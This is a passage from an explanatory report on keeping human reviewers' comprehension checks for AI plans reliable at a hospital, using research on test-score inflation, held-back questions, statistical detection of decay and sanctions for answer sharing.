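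Heavier sanctions make sense for managers because they can influence what everyone around them does. A junior auditor can hardly refuse to help the partner who writes their appraisal. The PCAOB permanently barred the former Dutch head of assurance from working for the firms it regulates and fined him $150,000. The SEC (2020) also charged three former KPMG partners individually for sharing answers and for their conduct during the investigation. One had deleted text messages containing answers and encouraged a junior partner to say the deletion was accidental.

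Heavy sanctions also give people a reason to hide what they did, so regulators offer smaller fines in return for honesty. Deloitte, PwC and EY in the Netherlands each paid roughly a tenth of what KPMG Netherlands did. The PCAOB said that their fines would have been significantly larger without their extraordinary cooperation. KPMG Netherlands had told the regulator that it knew of no answer sharing, although people on the boards that reviewed that statement had shared answers themselves. The cases differ in other ways, so cooperation may not explain the whole difference in fines.

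An organization can't count on regulators to do this work either. In 2025 the SEC brought 68% fewer accounting and auditing actions than the year before, and the audit regulator finalized 27% fewer, according to Cornerstone Research figures in CPA Practice Advisor (2026). No regulator appears to supervise comprehension checks on AI plans.

The blame-free rule and the sanctions can coexist if they apply to different things. Failing the check should carry no penalty. Sharing questions or answers should be penalized, and so should pressing a reviewer to pass, with heavier penalties for managers. A reviewer who gets last month's questions from a colleague and says so before the check should receive different questions and no penalty.

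## Measuring how far the check has decayed

Some questions will leak despite the rules, so the people who run the check need to know how reliably a pass still indicates understanding. They can't tell from the pass rate alone, because if it climbs from 60% to 90% in a year, reviewers may be reading plans more carefully or may have learned which questions to expect. Most of the evidence on how to distinguish the two comes from American schools, because states and districts have long judged schools by their test scores.

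### Bringing back an old test

A large, high-poverty urban district used one commercial achievement test, Test C, until 1986 and a newer one, Test B, from 1987. Third-graders' mathematics scores dropped by about half a school year after the switch, then recovered. In 1990, Koretz, Linn and colleagues gave Test C to 840 pupils in 36 of the district's schools (*The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*, 1991). The scores below are in grades and tenths of a grade, and 3.7 was average for third-graders in spring.

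| Test | Mathematics score of the median school |
| --- | --- |
| Test C in 1986, its last year of use | 4.25 |
| Test B in 1987, its first year | 3.7 |
| Test B in 1990 | 4.3 |
| Test C in 1990, after four years without it | 3.83 |

Scores on Test B recovered, but scores on Test C fell by about four school months, which suggests that the recovery did not reflect better mathematics. The 1990 gap between the tests was about six months after an adjustment for the age of Test C's national averages.

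The pupils may not have tried hard on a test that didn't count. To check this, the researchers gave another sample of pupils a second form of Test B a few weeks after the official one. The median mathematics scores were 4.9 on the official form and 4.8 on the second. Low motivation therefore probably doesn't explain the gap, although practice could have hidden a small loss of effort.

Another group took a test that covered the same content as Test B but used different kinds of questions, some open-ended. These questions may be harder for anyone, so the researchers had pupils in two other districts take both tests and adjusted for the difference in difficulty. The district's pupils still scored 15 percentile points lower in mathematics and 7 points lower in reading on the unfamiliar test.

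The reading results were less consistent. In 1990 the median pupil did about as well on Test C as on Test B. Reading scores on Test B had risen by only one month since 1987, so there may have been little score inflation.

*Source of Lake Wobegon*, an article critical of this research, calls the evidence for inflation "less than abundant" and notes that neither the district nor the tests have been identified. The researchers had promised confidentiality because districts feared the political consequences, and one district withdrew weeks before testing. Outsiders therefore can't check the result as they can comparisons that use public data.

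### State gains and an outside test

The usual outside test is the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which the federal government gives to samples of pupils. Teachers rarely prepare pupils for it. *Auditing for Score Inflation Using Self-Monitoring Assessments* (Koretz, Jennings and colleagues, 2016) cites studies in which gains on state tests were two to six times as large as gains on NAEP. It also cites a review that found a gain of about three-quarters of a standard deviation on Kentucky's fourth-grade reading test, enough to move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 77th, but no gain on NAEP.

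Kentucky's pupils did improve later. The state's fourth-grade NAEP reading scores rose between 1994 and 1998, but the 1998 sample excluded some pupils with disabilities, which might have explained the rise. *Ky.'s 1998 NAEP Gains Declared Statistically Significant* (Hoff, 1999) reports that a researcher compared the excluded pupils with similar ones who had taken the state's own test and concluded that the gain was as large as first reported. A program's scores can therefore be inflated even when its pupils are learning more.

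Researchers in Texas came across the problem while studying something else. RAND's *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* explains that state scores had an unusual relationship with scores on tests the researchers had given in a few schools, so they compared state scores with NAEP scores across Texas. In New York, the eighth-grade mathematics gain on the state test over three years was nearly seven times the NAEP gain over a four-year period that included those years. New York's education leaders publicly called the results misleading and promised less predictable tests.

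The newest comparison, *Two Watches* (reardon, Ho and Min, 2026), finds a much smaller discrepancy. It covers more than 600 two-year trends between 2009 and 2024, leaving out the pandemic. State scores rose faster than NAEP scores by an average of 0.05 standard deviations every two years, which would move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to the 52nd. States change their tests so often that it is hard to say how far the difference accumulates.

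Such differences can arise without inflation. A state may teach and test things that NAEP barely covers, so its pupils really have learned more of what the state wanted. *Two Watches* estimates the correlation between state and NAEP trends at 0.47 to 0.9, depending on the period and the assumptions about error. A correlation below 1 suggests that the tests partly measure different skills.

This explanation works less well for the urban district, because Test C had been its own test four years earlier. Koretz and Béguin (2010), in *Self-Monitoring Assessments for Educational Accountability Systems*, also think people use it too freely. A panel advising on NAEP had argued that any growth on NAEP should be enough to confirm a state's gains, partly because the two tests differ in format. Koretz and Béguin reply that people are usually not interested in format. If pupils can do a calculation only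 in the state test's format, the state score is misleading. The same argument applies to a reviewer who can say what the hospital would lose only when the question begins "If the new database fails".

### How narrow preparation raises a score

Koretz and Béguin treat a test as a sample of elements, meaning anything that affects the score or matters to its users. If $\zeta$ is the score and $\pi_i$ is a person's performance on element $i$, the element's weight in the test is

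$$\lambda_i=\frac{\partial \zeta}{\partial \pi_i},$$

or how much the score rises for a small improvement on that element alone. Each element also has a weight in what the score is supposed to show. Scores become inflated when people improve mainly on elements that weigh more in the test than they should.

Suppose the fallback accounts for 60% of the hospital's questions but only 25% of what reviewers need to understand. Reviewers start at 50% on everything, then concentrate on the fallback and reach 90% there while slipping to 40% on the rest. Their score rises from 50% to 70% (0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 40), but their understanding, weighted by what they need to understand, rises only to 52.5% (0.25 × 90 + 0.75 × 40). This gap can arise even if nobody cheats and every correct answer about the fallback reflects real knowledge.

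People can also learn quirks of the questions. School problems on the Pythagorean theorem usually have whole-number answers, so one test-preparation book told pupils to use the ratios 3:4:5 and 5:12:13 and their multiples. A pupil who does this may answer correctly without knowing the theorem.

Some studies have looked for such effects within a single test. One found that schools, especially disadvantaged ones, improved more over time on the more "teachable" questions. Kentucky reused some of its questions, which let Koretz and Sheila Barron compare new questions with reused ones. In schools whose scores had risen most, new mathematics questions were somewhat harder relative to reused ones in three of four comparisons, but reading showed no such pattern. Koretz and Béguin think the study probably understated the problem, because the new questions resembled the reused ones.

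### Mixing in held-back questions

Koretz and Béguin propose building the outside test into the ordinary one. Most questions stay the same, but a few avoid the patterns people have learned to expect. The gap in scores between the two kinds of question measures possible score inflation. Making the whole test unpredictable would take too much writing and make it hard to compare scores from year to year.

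Held-back questions can cover content that the regular checks neglect or test familiar content in an unfamiliar way. If the hospital's checks always cover what happens when the new database fails, one held-back question might be who can still open the old one. For another, reviewers might get a list of surviving prescriptions and have to work out when the failure occurred.

A ten-question check could include two held-back questions, without labelling them, so that reviewers put the same effort into them as into the others. The hospital can leave them out of the pass mark, at least until it knows how hard they are. With twenty reviewers a month, this gives 40 answers to held-back questions each month, or about 100 in two and a half months.

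Suppose reviewers get 88 of 100 ordinary answers right and 65 of 100 held-back ones, nearly the same percentages as the NASA pilots on familiar and new questions. If all the answers are independent, the standard error of the gap, which is the typical size of its chance error, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.88\times 0.12}{100}+\frac{0.65\times 0.35}{100}}\approx 0.058.$$

The gap of 23 percentage points is thus about four standard errors, far more than luck would normally produce.

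Real answers are less independent than this calculation assumes. If both sets of 100 answers come from ten questions each, one confusing question affects ten answers. With a correlation of 0.2 between answers to the same question, the standard error grows by a factor of $\sqrt{1+9\times0.2}\approx1.7$, and the gap shrinks to about 2.4 standard errors. Using more held-back questions, with fewer reviewers answering each, gives a clearer result than collecting more answers to the same questions.

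New York has tried the method in mathematics tests for three grades. In one study, researchers placed six held-back questions in a trial test that didn't count. In another, the real test gave each pupil four of them. A third study used the state's own new questions on topics it had never tested before. *Auditing for Score Inflation Using Self-Monitoring Assessments* reports that the questions worked as expected in many trials. For example, the gap was associated with scoring just below the proficiency mark the year before, and teachers have the strongest reason to drill those pupils. But several trials found nothing, and the researchers say the design of held-back questions needs more study.

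Few others seem to have adopted it. Nonpartisan Education Review, in a list of remarks it considers dismissive, quotes Koretz as writing in 2020 that efforts like this one "have not affected practice".

### The gap at launch

A gap of 23 points shows that reviewers find the held-back questions harder, but those questions may have been harder from the start. The hospital needs to compare this gap with the gap at launch, before anyone could prepare. The table pairs the same later scores of 88% and 65% with three possible launch results, each based on 100 answers to each kind of question.

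| Ordinary and held-back scores at launch | Gap at launch | Growth since launch | Growth in standard errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 88% and 65% | 23 points | None | 0 |
| 85% and 75% | 10 points | 13 points | 1.6 |
| 80% and 80% | None | 23 points | 2.8 |

The first row shows no sign of decay. The second may show some, but chance could easily explain a change of 1.6 standard errors. Because comparing two gaps involves the chance errors of both, reliably detecting a 13-point growth in the gap takes about 300 answers of each kind at launch and the same number again later. At the hospital, each round would take seven or eight months of checks.

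Including held-back questions in the first checks would give the launch value, but Koretz and Béguin see two problems with this. The writers don't yet know which patterns people will learn to exploit, and everyone who takes the first check sees questions that were supposed to stay unfamiliar. A partial solution is to write several sets of questions at the start, try each on a few people, and use them in turn.

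If the hospital adds held-back questions only after a year, it can design them around the habits reviewers have acquired. But it won't know how much of the first gap it measures comes from decay. It can still track whether the gap grows after that, or check whether it is wider in departments whose scores have risen fastest.

The hospital could also give both kinds of question to engineers at another hospital, as the researchers in the urban district did with two other districts. But outsiders may not try as hard. Koretz and Béguin describe a trial in which most high school students left difficult written questions blank. If outsiders skip the hardest held-back questions, those questions will look harder than they are, and the hospital will blame a growing gap on their difficulty.

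It also helps to choose the held-back question templates at random. If the hospital writes 50 templates at once and holds back ten, the two groups should be about equally hard. But if the templates' average scores typically differ from each other by 15 points, the two groups' averages will still typically differ by about five points by chance, so the hospital still needs the launch measurement.

The hospital should take its launch value from the first checks on which approvals depend, not from a low-stakes pilot with volunteers. The 2026 handbook chapter *Educational Measurement Fifth Edition Chapter 16* credits Koretz with showing that evidence from low-stakes testing isn't enough to justify using a test for accountability.

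### Other signs and their false alarms

**Answers faster than reading allows.** At 240 words per minute, a 60-word question takes 15 seconds to read. A reviewer who answers it correctly in four seconds had probably seen it before, like the pilot candidates who finished 60 questions in two minutes. One fast correct answer is weak evidence, since a guesser would be right a quarter of the time. Some reviewers read all the questions before answering any, which makes their recorded times too short. Comparing a reviewer's times on ordinary and held-back questions avoids some of these false alarms. But a reviewer who has memorized the answers can hide it by waiting a few seconds before clicking.

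**Near-identical wording.** Two reviewers who both write "the remaining exposure is acceptable given the 30-day window" may have shared an answer, or both may have copied the plan. The scorer should cross out copied text, as with memorized templates, and compare only what is left. Even then, twenty reviewers form 190 pairs, so if 1% of honest pairs look suspicious, each check will produce about two false alarms. Nearly identical answers from one reviewer about two different plans are more revealing, because the correct answers should differ.

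**Scores that cluster at the pass mark.** Scorers can also cause inflation. *Test-score inflation can boost graduation rates but comes with consequences* (Andrews, 2016) reports that graders of New York's high school exit exams had raised the scores of 40% of the students who fell just short of passing. At the hospital, many sevens and hardly any sixes would be a reason to check the scoring. But a few dozen scores will often look uneven by chance, and an honest policy of rechecking only near misses also produces some clustering. It is better to have people score each answer without knowing the reviewer's total.

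**Reviewers who pass the check find fewer seeded faults.** Suppose, as before, that reviewers who understand a plan find 80% of seeded faults and the others find 30%. If 96% of those who pass understand the plan, the group that passes will find about 78% of the faults. If only 62% understand it, the group will find about 61%. With 100 results from each period, that fall is about 2.7 standard errors. A fall could also mean that the faults have become harder to find, so the hospital should use the same kinds of fault in both periods. The comparison also misses decay if reviewers have learned where the faults usually are.

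### What a pass is worth

The hospital needs to know how likely a reviewer who has passed is to understand the plan. This depends on how many reviewers understand it and how often each group passes. Suppose 60% understand, and 95% of them pass. If a share $q$ of the others pass, the share of passing reviewers who understand is

$$\frac{0.6\times0.95}{0.6\times0.95+0.4q}.$$

In the false-pass table, a reviewer with a 40% chance of answering each of ten questions correctly passes 5.5% of the time. If that is the false-pass rate at launch, the formula gives 96%, so a pass is good evidence of understanding.

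Suppose the hospital uses the fixed pool of 50 templates described earlier, of which reviewers have seen about 67% after five checks. If a prepared answer always works on a familiar template, reviewers without understanding have about an 80% chance of answering each question correctly (0.67 + 0.33 × 0.4), and about 88% of them pass. Only 62% of the reviewers who pass then understand the plan, compared with 60% if the hospital approved everyone without a check.

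Prepared answers may also work only half the time. When they don't work, the reviewer has the usual 40% chance of answering correctly. Reviewers with prepared answers then have about a 60% chance of getting each question right, and 38% of them pass. Of all the reviewers who pass, 79% understand.

| Checks taken before | Templates already seen | Share of passes with understanding, if prepared answers work half the time | Same share, if they always work |
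| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0% | 96% | 96% |
| 1 | 20% | 93% | 87% |
| 2 | 36% | 88% | 77% |
| 3 | 49% | 85% | 69% |
| 5 | 67% | 79% | 62% |
| 10 | 89% | 72% | 59% |

The check loses most of its value as evidence early. In the last row, if prepared answers always work, a pass is weak evidence against understanding, because practically everyone who has rehearsed passes, while 5% of those who understand fail.

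If prepared answers always work, the overall pass rate rises from 59% at launch to 92% after five checks. A manager who saw only that rate would probably mistake the rise for success.

The result depends most on how often prepared answers work, which nobody has measured for reviewers of AI plans. It also depends on how many reviewers rehearse. If only half of those without understanding rehearse, and their prepared answers always work, the figure after five checks is 75% instead of 62%.

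Removing clues from the wording has a limited effect. If reviewers then have a 25% chance of answering unfamiliar questions correctly, the figure after five checks rises from 62% to 65% when prepared answers always work, and from 79% to 89% when they work half the time. Good wording is therefore still worthwhile as long as the templates resist preparation.

All these figures depend on the assumption that 60% of reviewers understand, which has little to do with the check itself. If 90% understood, the share of passers who understand would be 91% after five checks even with prepared answers that always work, but almost entirely because most reviewers understood to begin with. A fairer measure of the check is the pass rate of reviewers who understand divided by the pass rate of those who don't. A ratio of 1 means that passing gives no information about whether a reviewer understands. The ratio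 is about 17 at launch (95/5.5), 2.5 when prepared answers work half the time, and 1.1 when they always work.

The projection also assumes that the share of reviewers who understand the plan stays the same. Once reviewers find that they can pass without reading the plan, some will stop reading it. If the share who understand it falls to 40%, only 42% of passing reviewers will understand it, and the pass rate will still be above 90%.

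### When to replace, retrain or stop

Different combinations of results call for different responses.

| What has changed since launch | Likely cause | First response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary scores are up and held-back scores are not | Reviewers know the templates | Replace the most familiar templates |
| Both have fallen | Reviewers understand less, or the plans are harder | Give reviewers training and more time with each plan |
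| Both are high, but reviewers miss more seeded faults | The questions miss something that matters | Write questions about the kinds of fault they miss |
| Both are up, and reviewers find more seeded faults | Reviewers have learned something | Leave the check alone |

The hospital should decide in advance how large a change it will act on. If it measures the gap every month and reacts whenever the gap has grown by two standard errors, it has up to a 24% chance of at least one false alarm in a year without decay. Measuring every three months reduces this to about 9%. A single alarm justifies retiring a few templates, which takes little work, but the hospital should wait for a second alarm before it retrains everyone.

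The hospital needs an estimate of $q$ to decide whether to stop relying on the check. It can get one by repeating the no-plan baseline with a better-prepared panel. Colleagues who haven't seen the plan spend an afternoon with last year's questions and model answers, then take the next check. Giving a language model the same material takes less staff time and provides a first estimate, though the model may be better or worse than people at adapting old answers.

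If the hospital wants at least 90% of passing reviewers to understand plans that can harm patients, the figures above imply that $q$ can't exceed 16%. In the projection for a fixed pool of 50 templates, $q$ exceeds that limit after one check if prepared answers always work, and after two if they work half the time. If four people on a panel of twenty pass, the estimate of $q$ is 20%, but the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 44%. After such a result, the hospital should at least replace the templates. If a second panel does as well on the new ones, the hospital should stop accepting a written pass by itself and also question reviewers of dangerous plans in person.

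No one who benefits from high scores should make the decision. Koretz and Béguin note that held-back questions can only leave score gains unchanged or make them look worse, so a school system has little reason to adopt them without a change in policy or an independent third party. At the hospital, the patient safety office could publish the gap every quarter, even when it looks bad.

Reviewers can keep using the old questions to study even when a pass no longer counts, and the questions may still encourage some of them to read the plan. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and relied less on automation.

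Replacing the questions doesn't fix approvals the hospital has already accepted. Bodkin and colleagues propose that a company roll back affected releases after repeated failures of understanding. The hospital can start with approved plans it hasn't carried out. If it finds on Friday that the check had decayed before the migration's reviewers passed it, it should question them again before the switch on Sunday.
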